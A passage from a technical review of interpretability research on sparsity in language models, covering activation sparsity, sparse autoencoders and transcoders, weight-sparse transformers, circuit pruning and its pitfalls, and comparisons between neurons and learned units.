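In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, each feed-forward layer has 5,632 neurons. Without the penalty, 911 of them, or 16%, were active on an average token. With the coefficient that Cetin and colleagues recommend, fewer than 30 were active, or about 0.5%. Cross-entropy stayed within 2% of the unpenalised model's, and average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 46.4% to 46.2%. Performance began to worsen when the active share fell below about 0.5%. Larger models had fewer active neurons, with an average of 24 at 2 billion parameters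 compared with 39 at 0.5 billion.

The number of active neurons varied widely between tokens. Fragments of web addresses such as "doi" and "gov", which usually have a predictable continuation, activated the fewest neurons, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most. Even under the strongest penalty, which left less than one neuron active on average, a few tokens activated several hundred.

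As in sparse coding, a network can partly lower this penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging the weights that multiply them. Weight decay, which Cetin and colleagues also used, limits this. Shrinking activations also doesn't make them zero, so it doesn't explain why the number of nonzero activations fell about thirtyfold.

*Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) reports the opposite result. An ℓ1 penalty alone produced little sparsity and hurt performance more than the paper's own method did. The activation function may explain the disagreement. The paper's models start with SiLU, a smooth function that is zero only when its input is zero. If the models kept SiLU, the penalty could make activations small but rarely zero.

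Cetin and colleagues set out to speed up language models, and their largest model processed text 20.5% faster. They studied how many neurons each token activates but not what those neurons represent. If a token activates 30 neurons in a layer, each could be monosemantic or respond to a hundred unrelated things.

### Keeping only the largest activations

A top-k activation function keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so it limits the number of active neurons directly instead of penalizing activity. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied it to the hidden state at the end of each layer rather than to the neurons inside the feed-forward layers. Their largest model kept 64 of 2,048 values in all but the last two of its 24 layers. They introduced the limit gradually over the first fifth of training.

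| Measure | Ordinary model | Top-k model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 38.8% | 35.1% |
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 64.1% | 32.6% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 37.5% | 27.9% |

Guessing would give about 25% on the last two tests, so the top-k model lost most of what the ordinary model had learned. Takahashi and colleagues nevertheless call the accuracies competitive.

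They checked in two ways whether neurons had clear meanings. First, they measured two kinds of entropy, one for how widely a neuron's activity is spread over the vocabulary and one for how varied the similarities are between the tokens that activate it strongly. Both fell. However, a neuron that responds to two tight but unrelated groups of words would also score low on both, so low entropy shows that a neuron is selective but not that it is monosemantic. Second, they picked neurons with low entropy, labeled them by hand and amplified them. Amplifying a "work" neuron produced a story about a power plant and engines, and amplifying a "number" neuron produced a garbled list of number words. These neurons affect the output, but they are a handful chosen for being clear.

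Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made a more direct test. They applied top-k inside the feed-forward layers of a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. They trained 35 versions, varying the number of neurons per layer from 256 to 16,384 and the number allowed to be active from 8 upwards, with no limit in some. The loss roughly followed a power law:

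loss ≈ 1.70 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where K is the number of active neurons and M is the width of the layer divided by 256. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide compensates for it. The widest and sparsest version had 23% dead neurons, so for the rest of the study they chose one with 8,192 neurons per layer, of which 8 could be active and 3.5% were dead.

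To score a neuron, a language model described it from the text that activated it most. The same model then used only that description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same loss as the top-k model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
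| Ordinary, same width as the top-k model | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Top-k | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Width alone therefore explains only a small part of the gain. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons at several levels of activity and found a recognisable concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. Small groups of neurons were enough to reproduce individual predictions. Of 15 additional examples, 14 needed at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

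Automated scores like these deserve some suspicion, for the reason given in the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* derives conditions that any good measure of polysemanticity should meet, and no widely used measure clearly met them. Scores based on a language model's descriptions did worse than much simpler ones. Part of the gap in the table may also come from weak activations, which are harder to describe and which top-k deletes. But with top-k the next layer never receives the weak activations, whereas SoLU's normalisation restored them. Together with the inspection by hand, this makes *Sparse Transformer* the best evidence so far that activation sparsity can produce readable neurons in a language model, though the model was very small and its subject was easy.

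### Why cross-entropy can favour polysemantic neurons

The result is surprising because Bricken and colleagues had given up on this approach in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They had found polysemantic neurons even in models that allowed only one active neuron at a time, and concluded that models trained with cross-entropy will generally represent more features ambiguously rather than fewer clearly.

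In their example of one neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, the loss is 0.82 if the neuron fires on A alone and 0.69 if it fires on A and B. There is a general formula behind these numbers. The loss is whatever uncertainty remains about the feature once the neuron's state is known. If the neuron fires on a fraction q of inputs, the loss is

ln 4 − h(q), where h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

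and h(q) is largest when q is one half. Cross-entropy thus rewards the neuron for firing on half of the inputs, whichever features it has to collect to get there. For rare features this pressure is strong. With a hundred equally common features, the best single neuron fires on fifty of them.

Changing the assumptions changes the result. The table compares neurons that fire on one feature each with neurons that fire on two:

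| Version of the example | One feature per neuron | Two features per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| A occurs on half of inputs, the others on a sixth each | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Two neurons that can fire together | 0.35 | 0 |
| One neuron, with a charge of 1 added per firing | 1.07 | 1.19 |

In the second version, A alone already makes the neuron fire half the time, so adding B only hurts. The third version is worse for monosemantic neurons than the original, because if one neuron fires on A and B and the other on A and C, the two together identify all four features, like the digits of a binary number. So allowing several neurons to be active at once, as every practical language model does, doesn't remove the problem.

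The last version is the most relevant to sparsity penalties. If each firing is penalized by between 0.52 and 2.25, the monosemantic neuron is better than the polysemantic one. Below that range the polysemantic neuron is better, and above it the best solution is for the neuron never to fire. With a hundred equally common features, the range is 4.2 to 5.6. This range is proportionally narrower and does not overlap the first, so a single penalty is unlikely to suit features of very different frequencies.

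The argument also applies only when neurons are scarce. In the original example, three neurons that each fire on one feature are enough to identify all four, because the fourth feature is present when none of them fires. The number of neurons available probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Korznikov and colleagues had 8,192 neurons per layer for the limited subject matter of children's stories. When they trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of their sparse layers, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones.

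Finally, the example gives every feature a different next token. If A and B predicted the same token, a neuron could fire on both without making the prediction worse. Training with cross-entropy should therefore group features with similar predictions first. Cross-entropy alone doesn't explain why a neuron would combine Korean text with HTTP requests.

### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which leave the language model as it is. Given the activations x of the finished model, a sparse autoencoder computes

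f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c)  and  x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

where f_i is the activity of unit i, d_i is a direction of length 1 in the space of neurons, W_e is a table of weights, and b and c are biases. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ |f_i|

This is the loss function of sparse coding, but a single pass through an encoder replaces the search for coefficients. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which used the method on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, notes that neurons were the sparse causes that explained images in the vision research, whereas here they supply the data and the autoencoder's units are the causes. Using squared error also avoids the pressure that cross-entropy puts on neurons.

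In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues studied a trained language model that had one layer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 units on 8 billion samples of the model's activations, and examined one with 4,096 units most closely. One unit in that autoencoder responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit is active. That share rises from 25% among the unit's weakest activations to 98% among its strongest. Removing the unit's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

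No single neuron matched the Arabic unit. The unit's direction d_i had sizeable entries on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity followed the unit's most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. An autoencoder trained on a second model, which differed only in its random initialization, had a nearly identical unit (correlation 0.91), so the feature is unlikely to be an artifact of the autoencoder.

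### The limits of autoencoders

An autoencoder can optimize its objective perfectly and still mix features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* describes each autoencoder by three numbers: rate, the average number of active units; distortion, the average squared error; and polysemanticity, how far the units' directions are from the true features. Requiring less polysemanticity can never improve the best achievable combination of rate and distortion, and usually worsens it.

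The cost has a simple form if the features lie at right angles and are either absent or present at strength 1. In a monosemantic autoencoder, every feature that is present either activates its own unit, which adds 1 to the rate, or goes missing, which adds 1 to the distortion. Therefore

R + D = average number of features present

A polysemantic unit can beat this limit by representing two features at once. Suppose there are two features but room for only one unit. The features occur together with probability q, and each occurs alone with probability a. A unit for the first feature misses the second whenever it occurs, so its expected error is q + a. A polysemantic unit for the pair is right when both occur and off by one when only one does, so its expected error is 2a. The polysemantic unit is better whenever the features occur together more often than each occurs alone. The calculation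 is idealised, but it shows that better training wouldn't solve the problem, because the polysemantic unit does better on the training objective.

Researchers can rarely check whether an autoencoder has found a language model's true features, because they don't know what those features are. In the top-k model of Korznikov and colleagues, they can compare the autoencoder's units with known vectors instead, because each output of a feed-forward layer is exactly a sum of 8 such vectors, one per active neuron. The team trained an autoencoder on one layer's outputs, with the correct numbers of total and active units. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's true vector and the closest one the autoencoder found was 0.465, where 1 would be perfect and random vectors would give roughly 0.24. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input rather than from the output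 itself, reached 0.709. Neither method recovered the neurons exactly, even under ideal conditions.

### Comparing neurons with learned units

Autoencoders are worth their cost only if their units are better than the neurons a model already has. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran both through SAEBench, a set of tests designed for autoencoders, and found similar scores. One of the tests trains simple classifiers on the units' activity to detect properties such as sentiment. The table gives their accuracy for a middle layer of two models:

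| Input to the classifiers | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder units | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| All feed-forward neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| The ten most active neurons on each token | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Neurons of an untrained model | 0.798 | 0.837 |

The autoencoders score slightly higher, but the test is hard to trust as a measure of readable units, because an untrained model (last row) scored close to both methods and higher than the ten strongest neurons of a trained one. Ye and colleagues also inspected activations by hand and found recognisable concepts about as easily among neurons as among autoencoder units.

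Neurons and autoencoder units can also be compared by how many are needed to explain a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice between the singular and plural verb, then fixed all but the top ones at their average activity. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference almost completely, and fixing those 200 instead almost removed it. The same comparison with autoencoder units gave no better results.

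Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier studies concluded that neurons make poor circuits. First, those studies treated the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output as neurons. No activation function acts directly on that output, so its axes are not special in the way the hidden neurons' axes are, and circuits built from it needed about a hundred times as many units as circuits built from hidden neurons. Second, the studies used a noisy method to estimate each neuron's effect. The rest of the neurons' disadvantage disappeared when Arora and colleagues used a better method.

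The neurons in a small circuit may still be polysemantic. The test sentences follow a few templates and differ in whether a noun is singular or plural, so a neuron that tracks plural subjects and also responds to Korean text would look monosemantic on them. The same caution applies to larger surveys. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Tigges and colleagues on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which short descriptions of neurons predicted their strong activations. SoLU's history shows that this can imply little about their weak activations.

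Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, argue that neurons and learned units often perform alike because many of the learned units closely match single neurons. They examined 13 publicly available transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and looked for units whose incoming and outgoing weights both closely matched those of a single neuron. In late layers, such units accounted for about half or more of all unit activity. Ye and colleagues had reported that most transcoder units have no counterpart among the neurons. Both findings can be true because the matching units are a minority of the units but fire more than ten times as often as the rest.

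The other units look less trustworthy. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random initialization. For most dictionary sizes, the majority of the units that appeared in both transcoders matched neurons. Even with a million units, only about 22,000 appeared in both, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons when positive and negative activity are counted separately. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, they also compared the Jacobian of the transcoder, which measures how each output changes with each input, with that of the original layer. The similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron-like units alone, but only 0.05 for the other units.

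Neurons also made a better substitute for the original layer than a transcoder did. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction for the output. This changed the model's predictions less than using a transcoder, although the transcoder reproduced the layer's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to matter little to what the model does.

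Learned units still outperform neurons in early layers, where few of them have a matching neuron, possibly because the neurons there are more polysemantic. They are also much better at detecting very specific features. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder unit fired most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the best neuron did so in 20.1% of cases, which fits the idea that a shortage of neurons is part of the problem.

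The third is weak activations. Neurons were about as consistent as transcoder units when judged on their strongest activations, but clearly less consistent across their full range. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", no neuron in the layer Shabalin and Piotrowski studied stands for red. Three polysemantic neurons fire together, and the transcoder has units for red that combine two to four neurons. The researchers leave open whether the model itself uses that combination as a feature or the transcoder only found a convenient description.

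## Setting most weights to zero

Limiting activity restricts how many neurons can fire at once, but each neuron can still connect to every channel of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead, by training language models in which most weights are exactly zero.

### Counting connections

Suppose a feature depends on three channels of the residual stream and affects two others. A single neuron needs five nonzero weights to carry it, three incoming and two outgoing. If four neurons carry the feature together, each needs all five, for a total of 20. Spreading a feature over r neurons multiplies the number of weights by r. If the number of nonzero weights is fixed, the network could use the 15 extra weights to represent three more features of the same kind.

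Mixing features has a similar cost. Two such features that use different channels can share neurons in several ways:

| Arrangement | Weights per neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each feature | 5 | 10 |
| Both features spread over two neurons | 10 | 20 |
| Both features on one neuron | 10 | 10 |

The count rules out the rotated code in the second row but does not distinguish between the other two. If the features have a channel in common, putting them on one neuron even saves weights. The argument therefore supports single-neuron features more clearly than it supports monosemantic neurons. Sharing a neuron can still raise the loss, because the neuron writes to both features' output channels when only one feature is present. Sharing is also less necessary in a weight-sparse model, where an extra neuron uses only a few weights from the budget, so the layers can be much wider.

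The limit also makes the channels of the residual stream special. If a neuron reads from three of 2,048 channels, a random rotation of the stream would make it read from all 2,048, which would break the limit.

### Training under the limit

Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and all were trained on Python code written by larger language models. After every step of AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, the training program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. It does the same to biases and token embeddings. This limits only the number of nonzero weights, so it doesn't shrink the surviving ones as an ℓ1 penalty would.

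Training starts with all the weights and gradually tightens the limit on nonzero weights over the first half of the run, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. A weight at zero still receives gradients, but it can return only if a single step makes it larger than the smallest remaining weight. This may be why gradual tightening helps, since it lets training test many connections before removing most of them. Using a smooth penalty to learn which weights to drop gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

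Two details make the remaining weights easier to read. Where possible, the program leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons die. The models also have a dense table of which tokens tend to follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

### Smaller circuits

Gao and colleagues measure interpretability mainly by the size of circuits. A circuit is a set of nodes that can perform a task by itself. The nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

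Each of the 20 tasks was a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a pruning program learned which nodes it could freeze at their average activation while keeping the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Weight-sparse models needed about one sixteenth as many edges as dense models with the same pretraining loss.

Some of this difference is an automatic result of counting edges. A circuit with five input channels, five neurons and five output channels has 50 edges in a dense model, but in a sparse model only the nonzero weights count as edges. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) avoided this problem by counting nodes in a replication with models trained on simple stories. At the same task loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense ones on two of three tasks. On the third, telling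 questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

Counting a circuit's weights can lead to a very different conclusion from counting its nodes. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed weights from image classifiers after ordinary training and then retrained them to recover accuracy. With 90% of the weights gone, the circuit for recognising one class of image contained about a ninth as many weights as before, but it contained 15.8% of the nodes, up from 15.0%. The neurons that mattered most for a class didn't become more specific to it either.

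Zhang suggests that sparsity must be imposed during training to make circuits smaller, when the network can still organise its computation around the few connections it has. That would explain why Gao and colleagues got smaller circuits and Zhang didn't. Zhang didn't test this by training the same image classifier with sparse weights from the start and measuring its circuits.

### Which limit does the work

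At each node location, the sparse models also kept only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. This activation sparsity could partly explain why their neurons were readable, since Korznikov and colleagues found readable neurons in a model with sparse activations but dense weights.

When Gao and colleagues varied the activation limit alone, a moderate limit improved the trade-off between pretraining loss and circuit size, but a tight one made it worse. When they made the weights sparser, the kurtosis of the residual stream rose, even though the stream itself has no activation limit. They also found that weight sparsity lets a model have more active neurons before its features become polysemantic. The two limits therefore seem to support each other, and weight sparsity isn't just a side effect of the limit on activity.

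Weight sparsity alone gave less encouraging results. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small with sparse weights and no activation limit. On two of four tasks, removing the extracted circuit hardly affected performance or even improved it, so the circuit wasn't necessary. But this model kept about a third of its weights, far more than OpenAI's sparsest models, and the study tested circuits rather than the meanings of neurons.

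### How a model closes a quotation mark

One of the 20 tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this with an attention head, which moves information between tokens. Each token has a query, a key and a value, and the head gives the current token a mix of earlier values, weighted by how well their keys match its query. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

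1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron provides a signal that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value.
3. The last token has a constant positive query, so the head finds the opening mark and copies its type. This raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

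Most of the other nodes are the points where these components read from or write to the residual stream.

Gao and colleagues found that such circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the task. Freezing every node outside the circuit preserved performance, while removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged it.

The components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 could serve other tasks, so a clear role in this circuit doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic. Gao and colleagues therefore looked at the nodes' activity across all the pretraining data. One output of the attention head was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this node because it was unusually clear, and they report that only some of the circuit's nodes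 were monosemantic across the data.

In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. A circuit for counting nested brackets used six main channels, with 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues suggest that concepts may be spread out because a little superposition among small groups of nodes is useful to the model, or because the layers are still too narrow. Their models had thousands of channels, while large sparse autoencoders have millions of units.

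A node with one meaning may carry more than a yes-or-no value. In the bracket circuit, one node has three levels of activity, for positions outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. Gao and colleagues tried replacing every node in a circuit with a switch between two values, which worked on some tasks but not on others.

### When the pruned circuit is not the model's own

Drori's replication also found that pruning can produce a small, readable circuit that works differently from the model it came from. In one test, Drori changed a pronoun task so that the "correct" word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit that followed it with over 95% accuracy using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

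Other circuits performed real tasks, but not in the way the full model does. Some nodes changed meaning after pruning. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head that normally focuses on a person's name attended equally to every token.

Another task shows how a pruned circuit can mislead an analyst about the full model. The model reads a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and must continue with the pronoun that fits the first name. In the pruning examples, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both people had the same gender, while the full model gave it 0.81 on average.

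Normalisation is one cause. Removing most nodes makes the residual stream smaller, and the final normalisation scales it back up, which amplifies the remaining nodes. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits needed many more nodes. Zhang found that this effect can also distort comparisons between models. Without a similar correction, the heavily pruned image classifiers appeared to have smaller circuits than the dense one. A commenter on Drori's post proposed removing random or deliberately unhelpful sets of nodes during pruning, so that the program can't select a set whose effects happen to cancel.

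Drori objects to the pruning method but leaves open whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits fail stricter tests, in which nodes outside the circuit take values from other inputs instead of staying at their average.

The bracket circuit has better support because it correctly predicted a mistake in the unpruned model. In this circuit, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all previous tokens to measure nesting depth. If the model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and make a nested list look flat. The unpruned model did fail in this way on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

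### Explaining one weight at a time

If pruning is unreliable, researchers can instead study the weights without first choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could identify the inputs on which a single weight matters.

The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They then gave these places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of all tokens, the first step undid at least 75% of the damage, and the second undid at most 25%.

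These conditions prevent a rule from passing just because it is vague. For example, a rule that picks 40% of tokens at random would undo about 40% of the damage where it applies and 60% where it doesn't, so it would fail both parts of the test.

The researchers applied this test to weights in the feed-forward layers of four models. Two were a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, with the same architecture and training data. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed on new text, first on a single sample and then reliably across ten:

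| Model | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, where the sparse model's share is about six times the other's. The percentages can vary by up to 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the four models ranked in the same order with every language model tested.

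Single weights in dense models also tend to matter less, which makes their effects harder to measure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim checked for this by grouping weights by how much removing each one changed the loss. The sparse models did better in every group, and about a quarter of their most important weights had a reliable rule.

Most weights in the sparse models still failed the test, perhaps in part because the rules could describe only nearby tokens. The passing score was 0.75. For one weight in the quotation circuit, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, while a rule that could also use up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83. These rules can't express properties such as whether a phrase refers to a person. They also describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

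A neuron can be polysemantic even if each of its weights is readable. For example, a neuron could have one weight for Korean text and another for HTTP requests, and both weights could pass the test. The study's examples are more coherent. One neuron in the code model fires on numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights, including separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits.

A neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech. Six of its incoming weights raise its activity for words such as "said" and "whispered", and three lower it for words such as "thought" and "believed". These three seem to keep similar words from activating the neuron, which is useful for a neuron that carries a single feature. Someone who looked only at the neuron's strongest activations would miss this suppression.

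### Width, capability and cost

Removing more weights from a model of fixed width makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Doubling the width means training can select from about four times as many possible connections, while the average neuron keeps half as many nonzero weights, which leaves less to explain about each neuron. Training on more text also improves predictions, but it generally makes the circuits larger.

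Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of the difference arises because scattered nonzero weights make poor use of the fastest parts of the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Many neurons also stop activating during training, despite the rule that keeps their last few weights from being set to zero.

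Better software could make sparse models of this kind more efficient, but Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still lists both problems. A post about the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, justifies the inefficiency on the grounds that a weight of zero is certain not to carry interference between features.

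### From sparse models back to dense ones

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain existing dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one and connected the two with bridges, one before each attention or feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

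Training penalises errors in these translations. It also uses hybrids of the two models, in which either model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates the result, and the other model finishes the computation. The hybrids are trained to match the dense model's predictions. This pushes the sparse model to resemble the dense one at each layer as well as in its final output.

In one test, the researchers gave both models a string that began with a double quotation mark. They changed one channel in the sparse model to the value it would have for a single quotation mark, then used a bridge to translate this change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

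Gao and colleagues chose both channels by hand and call the results preliminary. A bridge usually translates one sparse channel into a pattern across many dense channels, so the test doesn't show that the dense model has a single neuron or channel for the type of quotation mark.

Another approach is to make an existing model sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a finished model further so that its attention heads use fewer links between tokens. The resulting circuits overlapped with the original ones more than expected by chance, but the model had also developed new pathways. These new pathways fit Zhang's suggestion that a network needs training under the limit to reorganise itself, although they also make the new circuits an imperfect guide to the original model.

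Yan and colleagues instead replaced each weight matrix W in GPT-2 Small with a product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This inserts new units between A and B, each with few incoming and outgoing connections. After brief further training, the converted model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model with the same number of nonzero weights that they had trained to be sparse from the start. The conversion used about 21 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training data, while training the other model used 2.9 billion.

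Yan and colleagues also split one matrix exactly into two dense ones to test whether the sparse connections mattered. The circuits then needed more edges, so adding new units alone wasn't enough. The units in the sparse version aren't GPT-2's own neurons, and Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that each is monosemantic. In a circuit for comparing numbers, four of the six units they examined responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two responded to syntax or names.
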